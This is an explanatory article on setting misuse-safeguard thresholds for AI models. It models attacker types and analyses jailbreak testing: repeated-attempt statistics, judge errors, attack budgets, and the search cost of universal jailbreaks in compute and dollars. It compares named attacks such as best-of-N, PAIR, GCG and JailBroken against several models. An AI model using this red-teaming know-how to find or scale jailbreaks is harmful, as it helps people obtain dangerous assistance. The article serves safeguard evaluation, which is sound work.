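# Modelling real attackers' search for jailbreaks when setting misuse safeguard thresholds

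## Safeguards, jailbreaks and the thresholds they must meet

Misuse safeguards are the measures AI developers take to stop people from getting harmful help from the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and software agents. Such help could include instructions for a chemical weapon or working code for a cyberattack. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Developers try to find jailbreaks before criminals do, mostly by paying people known as red-teamers to attack the model, and then judge whether the safeguards held up well enough. *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes how to make that judgement. It was published by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before and after release.

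Developers seldom rely on one safeguard. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses six. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. Classifiers, which are separate programs, screen users' messages and the model's answers, and can block either. The developer suspends and then bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard for banned users to open new accounts. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price drops to what an amateur might pay. Finally, it retrains the model and classifiers every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found.

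All six depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can switch off the monitoring and train the model to stop refusing requests.

### Why a universal jailbreak matters more than one bad answer

Some jailbreaks work on one question but fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking, and whoever finds it can reuse it.

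The difference is largely in how much work attackers must do. Suppose a harmful project needs answers to 50 questions, and each takes two hours of trial and error to extract. That is 100 hours of work for the first attacker, and about the same for the next. A universal jailbreak that took 40 hours to find would cut the first attacker's time by more than half, and anyone who later received a copy would need only minutes. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues have their red team work through a whole set of harmful requests and plot the number fulfilled against the time spent, a curve that a single embarrassing answer barely changes.

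Definitions of a universal jailbreak vary in strictness, so a reader comparing test results needs to know which one the testers used. Clymer and colleagues require a mechanical procedure that turns any question into a prompt yielding the same answer as unrestricted access would. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak in biology, requires a technique that works reliably across a wide range of prompts. *AI Security Leaderboard*, by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal once its attack success rate passes 75 per cent in at least one domain. That rate is the share of harmful requests on which the jailbreak obtains a harmful answer. A jailbreak that fails on one question in five would therefore meet FAR.AI's definition but not the one Clymer and colleagues use.

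By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so a threshold that required their complete absence would have barred all of those systems. A threshold can sensibly be based on the effort needed to find a jailbreak, because that effort differs between systems. Between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold.

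### What a threshold decides

A threshold here means the level of resistance to attack that safeguards must reach before a developer releases a model or keeps it in service. Developers also use the word for the level of dangerous capability at which a model needs safeguards at all. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the second sense. The company's researchers test the model on tasks that represent misuse, and if it scores below a chosen line, they argue that it needs no mitigation. Under this approach, the strength of the safeguards matters only for models above the line.

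Most large developers have published policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, explains that once a model's measured capability crosses a threshold, the developer applies measures it named beforehand. Crossing a lower threshold may mean restricting the model to verified users, and crossing a higher one may mean no public release, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos model because of its hacking ability.

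In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers did not yet resist attacks as well as it believed more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause gave its researchers six more weeks, and it could be extended if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained the reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that whether anyone can misuse a system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

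The hypothetical developer in the safety case does not deploy a model if its estimated risk is above a threshold T. After deployment, it keeps red-teaming the model, and it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the estimate exceeds T. This threshold is an amount of expected harm, such as deaths or financial losses per year, and the safeguards must be resistant enough to keep expected harm below it. The most extreme restriction is to withdraw the model, which governments can also impose. According to The Next Web, the White House shut down a model in 2026 that Anthropic had first withheld and then released.

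### The Institute's five principles, and where the attacker comes in

The AI Security Institute sets out its principles as five steps. In the first, the developer states what the safeguards must achieve, usually by rewriting its own usage policy. For example, "Users may not use the model for cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from using the model for cyberattacks". This step also introduces the attacker model, which is the stated assumptions about who attacks, with what skill, budget and goal, and when they stop. The Institute calls it valuable to include the attackers considered and any assumptions made, but this understates their importance, since the later steps depend heavily on them.

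In the second step, the developer lists its safeguards, which the Institute sorts by function. System safeguards stop attackers who have access to the model from obtaining harmful behaviour, access safeguards stop attackers from getting access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. The scheme does not cover protection against model theft.

The third step is to gather evidence from red-teaming, tests on existing sets of harmful prompts and automated attacks, and to have outside parties collect or check it. The attacker model determines how capable the testers must be. Clymer and colleagues, whose safety case follows the five steps, require red-teamers who are on average more competent than the attackers of concern, have comparable resources and have good reason to try hard. A developer cannot show that its red team meets this requirement unless it has specified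 which attackers it is concerned about.

The fourth step is a plan for regular reassessment, because people develop new jailbreaks after release. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also expects more people to attempt to evade safeguards over time, so an attacker model written before launch can go out of date. Fifth, the developer combines the evidence and the plan into a justification that the safeguards meet the requirement, preferably one that outsiders can review.

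Actual policies contain little detail on the first step. Zhang collected every description of an attacker from the safety policies of twelve developers, as they stood in April 2026. Magic, a developer of coding models, gave one of the fullest, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Amazon's policy refers to a "moderately skilled actor" for cyberattacks. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either weapons or hacking. Several developers promise realistic testing, but Zhang objects that nobody can check whether a test is realistic without knowing which attacker it is meant to represent. For example, whether a test should count a success within five attempts or within a hundred depends on how much time and money the attacker has. Magic's description includes a budget, but none of the descriptions Zhang collected covers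 when an attacker would give up.

### Four kinds of attacker

There is no agreed list of attacker types, but four types cover most of the cases a threshold must address. They differ most in what makes them stop.

| Attacker | Goal | Skill and means | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum novice | Small gains, curiosity or standing among peers | Little skill, little money; mostly copies what others post | Borrowed jailbreaks fail and a few evenings of effort bring nothing |
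| Seller of criminal services | Income from selling jailbreaks, access or finished output to other criminals | Moderate skill; can spread the cost of a search over many customers | Expected sales no longer cover the search and upkeep |
| Well-funded team | Espionage, sabotage or large thefts | Experts, staff, automated tools and months of time | Another model, tool or method does the job sooner or for less |
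| Person or group seeking mass harm | Deaths or destruction | Anything from none to expert; often short of money | Money, time or nerve runs out, or the plan comes to look hopeless |

The entries are simplifications, and those in the last column are assumptions that need evidence. The first three columns are partly supported by existing work. Timm and colleagues cite cases of lone actors using models to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups using them in combat and daily operations, and states using them in cyberattacks. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has sorted attackers who might steal a model's parameters into five tiers, which Zhang summarises. The tiers range from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A small seller of criminal services would fall roughly in the second tier, which covers a single proficient individual with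 a few weeks and up to $10,000. Crime syndicates are in the third.

In the safety case, a "novice" is a lone individual with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. This novice belongs in the last row of the table. A novice on a forum may have the same skill and money, but has a much smaller goal and will probably give up much sooner.

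A safeguard succeeds against the seller once searching for a jailbreak costs more than the jailbreak will earn, even if one remains to be found. Someone bent on mass harm has no revenue to weigh against the cost, so a longer or more expensive search deters that person only if they run out of money or patience. The well-funded team presents a different difficulty, because it may stop while it still has the means to continue if it decides the model is not worth the effort.

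Testers can imitate some of these people only roughly. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, warns that an organisation may not be able to match an attacker's time, resources or specialist knowledge, and that imitating an attacker realistically can be dangerous or unethical.

### Harms that add up and harms that need happen only once

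Volume harms are kinds of misuse in which each success does limited damage, but the total damage grows with the number of attackers. Fraud is the clearest example, and producing sexual images of real people without their consent is another. The NIST draft lists enabling more people to take part as one way a model can add to harm, and this may be the main way for volume harms. Single-event harms are those in which one success is a disaster, such as a biological weapon that works.

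The same safeguard can be good enough against fraud and poor against weapons development. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people would use a model for fraud and safeguards stop 95 per cent of them. Then 500 get through, and losses fall by about 95 per cent. If 20 people seek help with a weapon, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent. To bring it down to 1 per cent, the safeguards would have to stop all but about one such attacker in 2,000. An attacker who gets past the safeguards is still some way from causing a disaster. The NIST draft points out that such harms usually take a chain of tasks, often involving physical equipment and materials that no model supplies. However, the assumption of independence understates the risk, since one shared universal jailbreak could let all 20 through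 at once.

The threshold for volume harms can therefore be set for the typical attacker. If searching for a jailbreak isn't worth the effort for most fraudsters, some successful jailbreaks are tolerable. For single-event harms, the threshold has to hold against the most persistent attacker who might plausibly appear. Cyberattacks include both volume harms, such as routine extortion, and single-event harms, such as disabling a power grid.

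### When the test ends and when the attacker stops

In a fixed-budget test, the tester decides beforehand how many attempts or hours each attack gets and reports the success rate at that limit. In FAR.AI's fixed-budget test of July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled under expert guidance, and none proved universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the leading models of the time. The test's design set the total at 1,500, but a real attacker has no preset limit and stops when another attempt no longer seems worth its cost. That depends on the prize, the cost of an attempt, how promising the failures so far have looked, and what other options are available. A forum novice might quit after ten attempts, while a jailbreak seller with customers waiting might go far beyond 1,500. For the two models that withstood the test, Timm and colleagues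 therefore give only a lower bound on the cost of a universal jailbreak, and they add that the true cost could be arbitrarily higher.

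## What a test with a fixed number of attempts can tell you

In most published jailbreak tests, the testers take a list of harmful requests, usually between 50 and 200 from a public collection, and run an attack on each, up to a fixed number of attempts. People cannot read tens of thousands of answers, so a program called the judge labels each one as harmful or not. A request counts as broken if the judge labels at least one answer to it as harmful. The testers report the share of requests broken within the attempt limit as the attack success rate.

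The share of requests that get through within a fixed number of attempts can differ greatly from the share of single attempts that succeed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, sent each of 100 requests 100 times to Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model. One safeguard stopped 99.8 per cent of attempts and another stopped 95.6 per cent. Yet over 100 attempts, 12 requests got through the first safeguard and 10 got through the second. The second let through about twenty times as many single attempts, but the two offer similar protection against an attacker who can try each request 100 times.

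### The formula for repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent, so one failure does not change the odds of the next. The chance that K attempts all fail is (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.01 of success, the chance of at least one success is about 1 per cent for one attempt, 60 per cent for 90 and 98 per cent for 400. The safeguards are equally strong in all three cases. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use these figures in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* to explain why success rates measured under different caps on attempts are not comparable. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 100 here, and half of attackers would succeed by the 69th attempt.

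A test with few attempts can easily miss a small p. In an experiment from October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, old open-weight model, without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none succeeded. With 100 answers per request, even the judge that counted the fewest successes, out of three, found a harmful answer to half the requests. If every request were equally hard, p would be about 0.7 per cent, and a one-attempt test of 50 requests would show no successes about seven times in ten.

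A run of failures only sets an upper limit on p. After 100 failures, p could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. After 1,500 failures, as in FAR.AI's test, it could be as high as 0.2 per cent, or one in 500. This calculation assumes all the jailbreaks were equally likely to work, which is doubtful because only some were assembled with expert guidance.

The formula also fails if the attempts don't differ from one another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found this flaw in an early version of their own test. They had switched off the randomness in the model's answers, and one of their attacks sent the same prompt every time, so its 100 attempts were one attempt repeated. Each answer looked normal when read alone. They now recommend reporting the number of distinct answers to each request divided by the number of attempts. A figure far below 1 suggests that attempts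 were repeated, although a safeguard that always returns the same refusal also lowers it.

### When some requests never succeed

The formula describes a single request, but the requests on a list differ in difficulty. The table compares three invented lists, each with an average chance of success at the first attempt of 1 per cent.

| Attempts per request | Uniform list: every request has p = 0.01 | Half-and-half list: half have p = 0.02, half have p = 0 | All-or-nothing list: one in 100 always succeeds, the rest never |
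|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 90 | 60% | 42% | 1% |
| 400 | 98% | 50% | 1% |

On the half-and-half list, success levels off at 50 per cent however long the attacker continues. On the all-or-nothing list, trying again gains nothing.

A test with one attempt per request gives the same result for all three lists, and a test with ten attempts barely separates the uniform list from the half-and-half one. Allowing more attempts doesn't solve this if the testers report only the final figure. Suppose they measure a success rate of 42 per cent after 90 attempts. The half-and-half list would produce that result, but so would a list on which every request has p = 0.006. After 400 attempts, the success rate would be 50 per cent on the half-and-half list and 91 per cent on the other. A developer who set a threshold using the 90-attempt figure would treat the two lists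 as equally safe.

Differences this large occur in practice. Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran the same attack against several combinations of model and safeguard. In one combination, 2.9 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and 100 attempts at each request broke 6 per cent of the requests. In another, 2.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded, but 100 attempts broke 54 per cent of the requests. If every request had been equally hard, 100 attempts would have broken around 94 per cent of them in both cases.

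Testers can narrow the possibilities by publishing the number of successes for each request. After 100 attempts, the uniform list would leave about 37 per cent of requests unbroken, and the half-and-half list about 57 per cent. No finite test can show that p is exactly zero for a given request. A plateau at 50 per cent is reassuring about a biological weapon only if the requests that never succeed include the ones a weapon-maker would need.

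All of this treats each request as a separate search. That assumption fails for a universal jailbreak, which works on many requests, so averages over separate requests can look good until someone finds one.

### Judge errors build up with repetition

The more answers a judge reads, the more chances it has to make a mistake. Suppose a model refuses every request, and the judge wrongly marks 1 per cent of the refusals as harmful. If those mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. A model that never gives a harmful answer would then have the same test results as one that gives one in every 100 attempts.

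Some judges make far more mistakes than that. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97 per cent of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Going by Gao's figures, it wrongly flagged roughly 16 per cent of the harmless answers in the set. That rate is probably lower in an ordinary test, because most answers there are plain refusals, which are easy to classify.

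The other three judges were general chat models, and they missed between 35 and 94 per cent of the harmful answers. For a release decision, misses are the more dangerous mistake because they make safeguards look stronger than they are. Repeated attempts make up for some misses, since a judge that misses one harmful answer may catch the next. Later attempts don't correct a false success, so a higher cap on attempts tends to raise the measured success rate.

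Judges can give very different success rates for the same answers. In one of the combinations that Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested, one judge counted 1.9 per cent of attempts as successes and another counted 18 per cent. Over 100 attempts, the two figures rose to 41 and 99 per cent of requests. In the experiment with unchanged requests, Nguyen and colleagues obtained success rates of 100, 80 and 50 per cent from three judges. The judge that gave 100 per cent was a program that only looked for common refusal phrases, and some of the answers it passed were incoherent. One of the researchers read the answers informally and estimated a success rate of about 42 per cent.

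Attacks that rely on many attempts benefit most from such errors. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, had people label more than 6,000 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. One of the attacks they compared was best-of-N, which tries up to N random variations of a request and keeps any success. In one comparison, it had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. Four widely used judges performed only slightly better than chance on the labelled answers. Because a first judge had flagged all of these answers, that result applies to difficult cases and not to everything a judge reads.

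Schwinn and colleagues advise testers to collect several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. With the 1 per cent error rate above, requiring three flagged answers in 100 attempts would cut the chance of a false result from 63 to 8 per cent. But it would miss about two-thirds of the requests on which 2 per cent of attempts really succeed. Strong safeguards should produce few flagged answers, so for a high-stakes threshold it is better to have a person read them all.

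Asking the same judge repeatedly helps less. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted a success only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row, which lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when the researchers removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts. Repeated judging had filtered out random errors, but it cannot correct mistakes the judge makes every time.

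A harmful answer may also be of little use to an attacker. Zhang, Liu and colleagues counted 67 of 100 requests as successful jailbreaks against one safeguard on Llama-3.1-8B, another small open-weight model, but only 24 of those produced an answer with specific, usable detail. A threshold for weapons should probably be based on the smaller number, while one for harassment might use the larger, because in harassment the text itself does the harm.

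### What changes when the budget changes

In 2026, three groups varied the attack budget and measured the effect. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison. It tested 11 attacks on five target models with 200 requests, allowing each attack up to 100 calls per request and stopping at the first success. A call is one answer from the model under attack. The paper uses calls as its unit because every attack on a model behind an interface has to make them and anyone can count them. Calls are also scarce in practice, since developers limit traffic and suspend accounts.

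On Llama-3.1-8B, the better attack depended on the number of calls allowed. TAP, an adaptive attack that changes in response to the target's answers, succeeded on 60.5 per cent of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5 per cent for best-of-N. After 100 calls, best-of-N led by 96.0 to 91.5 per cent. Chance may explain part of that lead, which amounts to nine requests out of 200, but TAP had clearly lost its early advantage.

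The success rate at 100 calls also does not show how soon an attack succeeds. On the same model, the ReNeLLM attack broke 99.0 per cent of requests and needed an average of 2.5 calls for each. Best-of-N had nearly the same success rate but needed an average of 27.4 calls. A forum novice who quits after ten attempts would therefore be much more likely to succeed with ReNeLLM. The weakest of the 11 attacks broke only 29.5 per cent of requests within 100 calls, so a low score from a single attack may mean only that the testers chose a weak one.

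Some attacks use a whole conversation instead of a single message. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these on 159 requests, under an ample budget and a limited one. The ample budget allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target, and each attack ran much as its inventors had designed it. The limited budget allowed ten exchanges, at most three retries at any step, and no restarts after a failure. The researchers also recalculated the results, counting a success only when three different judges agreed. The table gives the success rates against GPT-5.

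| Attack | Ample budget, attack's own judge | Limited budget, attack's own judge | Ample budget, three judges agree | Limited budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

The smaller budget nearly halved CoA's success rate and had almost no effect on Crescendo's. Zhang, Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks' design, since those that lost most depend on backtracking or restarting with a new plan. The choice of judge affected CoA and FITD even more than the smaller budget did. With both controls, XTeaming moved from third to first and Crescendo from last to second. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of exchanges, because the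 smaller budget also restricted retries and restarts. Requiring three judges to agree can only lower a score, so the strictest column probably leaves out some real successes.

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks with a much smaller change. On Vicuna-7B, an old open-weight model, one attack succeeded on 32 per cent of requests with one answer per request, while its rival succeeded on 64 per cent with up to 25. When both were allowed at most five answers, the first attack's success rate rose to 66 per cent and the rival's fell to 16 per cent. The rival also went from five separate searches to one, so the cap on answers alone may not explain the reversal. The researchers ran the test only once, on 50 requests. At that sample size, a success rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, but the 50-point gap after the change is far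 too large to be explained by the choice of requests.

### Estimating large budgets from small ones

Testing 1,000 attempts per request takes ten times as much compute as testing 100, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the result for 1,000 attempts from the result for 100. Putting each request's observed success rate into the repeated-attempt formula is an obvious method, but it gives too low an estimate. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets p = 0 and counts as unbreakable, even though its true p may be 0.005, in which case 1,000 attempts would almost certainly break it.

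SABER, a method from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoids this by estimating how p varies across the whole list. The testers first make n attempts on every request and count the successes. They then fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. A small α means that many requests have a p close to zero. Under this model, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α) as the number of attempts N grows, which gives the estimate:

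success rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success rate at n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose an attack breaks 60 per cent of requests in 100 attempts. If α is 0.4, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 84 per cent. If α is 0.2, it is 75 per cent, because more of the remaining requests are very hard to break.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 requests, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The largest error among the 12 combinations was about six points. They also used the method in reverse to estimate how many attempts an attack needs to succeed on 95 per cent of requests, which is closer to what someone setting a threshold wants to know. They based these estimates on 200 attempts per request, and predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts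 in three cases where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

These are good results within the range tested, but SABER's estimate approaches 100 per cent as N grows, whatever the data, because a Beta distribution cannot represent a group of requests with p exactly zero. On the half-and-half list, the estimate would keep rising towards 100 per cent even though the true rate never passes 50 per cent. This error is on the cautious side for a developer, but it could make a sound safeguard look ineffective.

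Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried to repair this by adding a share of requests that never succeed. Their version did not match even the data they had fitted it to. For one model it gave 55.3 per cent at 100 attempts, against a measured 67.0 per cent, and it was also too low for the other two models. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while a long tail succeeded only rarely, and no single Beta curve fits both groups. They drew no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts. Since they also used a different fitting procedure, their result does not refute SABER itself. It does suggest checking that the fitted curve reproduces the measured results, which takes little work, before using it to predict others.

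SABER also treats the judge's verdicts as correct, so even an accurate prediction for 1,000 attempts would include any false alarms the judge had accumulated by then. Feng and colleagues add that a fitted curve applies to only one combination of attack, model, judge and list of requests, so changing any of them requires a new fit.

The assumption that attempts are independent also limits the method. An attacker who learns from failures raises p over time, and a developer who bans suspicious accounts may end the search early. SABER can estimate how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed through random variation, but not how likely a thoughtful attacker is to succeed with the same 1,000 attempts.

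### The case for a fixed budget, and the reply

Despite these problems, a cap on attempts makes it easier to compare models. If two models face the same attack, requests, judge and number of attempts, a difference in their scores probably reflects a difference in their safeguards. Testers also know the size of the test beforehand. With 100 requests and 100 attempts at each, they need 10,000 answers for each combination of attack and model, whereas an open-ended search of a strong system might never finish. A fixed test is also easy to repeat, which matters to a developer that retrains its classifiers every day, like the one in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, and needs to check overnight that nothing has become worse.

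The objection to a fixed cap on attempts is that testers choose it for their own convenience, and attackers are not bound by it. Safeguards can look adequate at 100 attempts and fail by 400, and a comparison between two models may come out differently at another cap. Repeating a test makes its result more precise but does not make the cap more realistic. Adaptive attacks have also repeatedly broken defences that had passed static tests, in which the testers fix the attack in advance.

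A test with a fixed cap can also overstate the risk. Many tests leave out account bans and traffic limits, so they may give attackers hundreds of attempts that a real service would never allow. A developer who relies on bans should include them in the test, or at least estimate how many attempts an attacker gets before losing an account.

Testers can address much of the first objection with little extra work. If they keep the full record of a test with 100 attempts per request, they can publish the results for every number of attempts up to 100 instead of only the final result. They can also base the cap on the attacker model. If that requires more attempts than they can run, an extrapolation with its uncertainty stated is more useful than a precise figure for a number of attempts at which the attacker would never have stopped.

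A count of attempts still leaves out many of the resources an attacker uses. When limited to 20 calls to GPT-5 per request, ReNeLLM also made an average of 26 calls to a helper model that rewrote its prompts. He et al. acknowledge that their attempt limits also omit the length of the answers, the price of access and the work of writing prompts by hand, all of which cost-based measures try to include.

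## Measuring the cost of finding a jailbreak

Someone setting a threshold needs to know the search cost, which is the money, computation and labour an attacker uses before finding a jailbreak that works reliably. Researchers have measured it in computation, dollars and expert hours, but each measure leaves out some of the resources an attacker uses.

| Unit | What testers count | What they leave out |
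|---|---|---|
| Computation | Arithmetic done by every model the attack uses | Labour, the risk of detection, jailbreaks copied from other people |
| Dollars | Fees for using the target model | Labour, building the tools, replacing banned accounts |
| Expert hours | Working time until the first success | Computing bills, earlier experience, differences in skill |

### Computation

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model performs about two FLOPs per token for each of its parameters, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion FLOPs, or 4 teraFLOPs, to process 250 tokens.

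In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compare very different attacks by the FLOPs they use, counting those of the target model, any helper model that rewrites prompts, and the judge. In their main experiment, they ran three attacks on small open-weight models, with 200 harmful requests and up to ten steps per request. For each limit on steps, they calculated the average computation used per request and the share of requests for which the attack succeeded. Plotting this share against computation gives a risk-compute curve. The more steeply it rises, the less computation an attacker needs to break the model.

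To compare curves, they use the compute to 50 per cent risk, which is the average computation per request at the point where the attack has succeeded on half of the requests. If an attack does not reach that point within ten steps, the figure is infinite. The table gives the results, in teraFLOPs, for the smallest and largest of three Qwen2.5 models. JailBroken picks from ready-made templates, PAIR has a second model revise the prompt after each failure, and GCG needs access to the target's parameters.

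| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailBroken | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold |
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20-fold |

The larger model looks far more secure when tested only with GCG. But an attacker who can choose will use JailBroken, which also broke more requests on the 7-billion-parameter model (94 per cent within ten steps, compared with 73 per cent for GCG). A threshold should therefore be based on the least effort needed to find a jailbreak with any available attack.

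The same reasoning applies to safety training. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given additional safety training. Against the retrained version, PAIR needed 45 teraFLOPs to reach 50 per cent risk, up from 31, but JailBroken still needed the least compute, and its figure rose only from 21 to 25. GCG never reached 50 per cent against the original model but did against the retrained one, at 189 teraFLOPs.

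An average over all requests can also hide how little compute an attacker needs for one kind of harm. In the retrained model, the compute needed to reach 50 per cent risk varied about fivefold between categories, with harassment and cybercrime at the two extremes. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the safety training contained more examples of some harms than of others. The gap comes from one small model and one attack, so it may be larger or smaller elsewhere. A developer worried about cyberattacks should still use the cybercrime figure, not the average.

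FLOPs don't depend on anyone's hardware or prices, but they can be a poor guide to what an attacker pays. The text lengths reported by Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the judge read roughly six to twelve times as many tokens as the target wrote. When the target was the same size as the judge, most of the computation in the JailBroken attack therefore went into judging, which attackers can avoid by reading the answers themselves. Estimating FLOPs also requires the number of parameters, which developers of closed models seldom publish.

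Copied jailbreaks are a larger problem for this measure. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, a 2024 paper that also measures attacks in FLOPs, describes the extreme case, in which an attack using a list of ready-made jailbreaks found online would count as taking zero FLOPs. The measure also understates the work behind some published attacks, because they rely on prompts prepared in advance.

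FLOPs also don't reflect the risk of getting caught. Attackers can do heavy computing unobserved on their own machines, but every call to the target gives its developer another chance to notice them, as Menon and Cheng point out in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026). They reduce the credit for a success by up to 20 per cent, depending on how much of its call limit the attack used. This lowered PAIR's score against one small model from 60 to 48 per cent. However, they chose the 20 per cent figure themselves, and a success at PAIR's limit of 20 calls loses as much credit as one at GCG's limit of 250. A developer could improve on this by measuring how often its own monitoring catches an attacker per hundred calls.

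The simplest measure is the average effort per successful jailbreak, which can be calculated without FLOPs or a curve. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) divides the average effort per request, including failures, by the success rate. If an attack makes eight attempts per request on average and breaks 20 per cent of requests, each success takes an average of 40 attempts. The paper's own defence raised the effort per success to between 3 and 122 times that for the undefended model, depending on the attack. The highest figure comes from an attack that broke only two of 120 requests (1.7 per cent), and one more success would have lowered it to about 80. Strong safeguards leave few successes, so the measure is least precise for the models closest to meeting a demanding threshold.

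### Dollars

Timm and colleagues turned FAR.AI's test of July 2026 into prices. They estimated what an attacker would pay in usage fees to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models, and FAR.AI publishes the ranking as its AI Security Leaderboard. They started from 67 known techniques, most of them public, which allow more than 100 million combinations. The 1,000 random candidates came from this pool, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. Each candidate then went through up to three stages:

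1. The candidate faces eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. It advances in a domain if it succeeds on at least four of the eight.
2. It faces 24 new requests in that domain and must succeed on at least 12.
3. It faces the full set of 72 requests for the domain. If it succeeds on at least 54, or 75 per cent, it counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

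The early stages save money by screening out weak jailbreaks, and they rarely reject effective ones. A jailbreak that works on 75 per cent of requests has about a 3 per cent chance of failing the first stage, while one that works on 10 per cent of requests has about a 0.5 per cent chance of passing it.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's list of candidates was shorter but produced 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Against Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random candidates was universal in at least one domain, compared with three in four of the red-teamer's. An attacker with the red-teamer's experience would usually need to try only one or two candidates to find one that works.

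The automated judge probably made the models look somewhat more resistant to jailbreaks than they were. Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 answers. The judge wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of failed attempts as successes, but missed 23.6 per cent of real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent bar. The misses must be less evenly spread than that, because ten biology jailbreaks passed against Grok 4.3, an older version. Even so, the test could easily have missed a working biology jailbreak.

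#### From an average to the cost of a first success

For its headline figures, FAR.AI divided the amount spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which gave $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is the same kind of ratio that Miah and colleagues use, with dollars as the measure of effort. The search found 63 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it must have cost roughly $3,700 and $5,000 respectively.

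An attacker needs only one jailbreak, but has to be sure that it works. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled a sequential attacker, who tests candidates one at a time in random order and stops at the first that proves reliable:

expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

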